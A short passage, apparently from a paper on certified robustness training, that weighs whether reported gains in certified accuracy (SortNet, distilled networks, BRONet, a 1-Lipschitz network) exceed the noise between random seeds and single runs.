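The last two L1 results exceed the variation between seeds in CTBENCH, but not the combined effect of seeds and minor settings. Differences of 1 to 2 points are also doubtful when each figure comes from a single run, because both figures can be off. SortNet's 1.39-point improvement over its original paper is one such difference.

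A small difference can still be real if enough runs support it. De Palma's distilled networks gained only 0.92 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but with six runs per method, the confidence intervals did not overlap. On MNIST, results vary so little between seeds that differences of a few tenths of a point can be meaningful.

Noise is far too small to explain the gains from weaker losses at 2/255, BRONet's gains from generated images, or the 31-point gap between training and test accuracy in Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz network.
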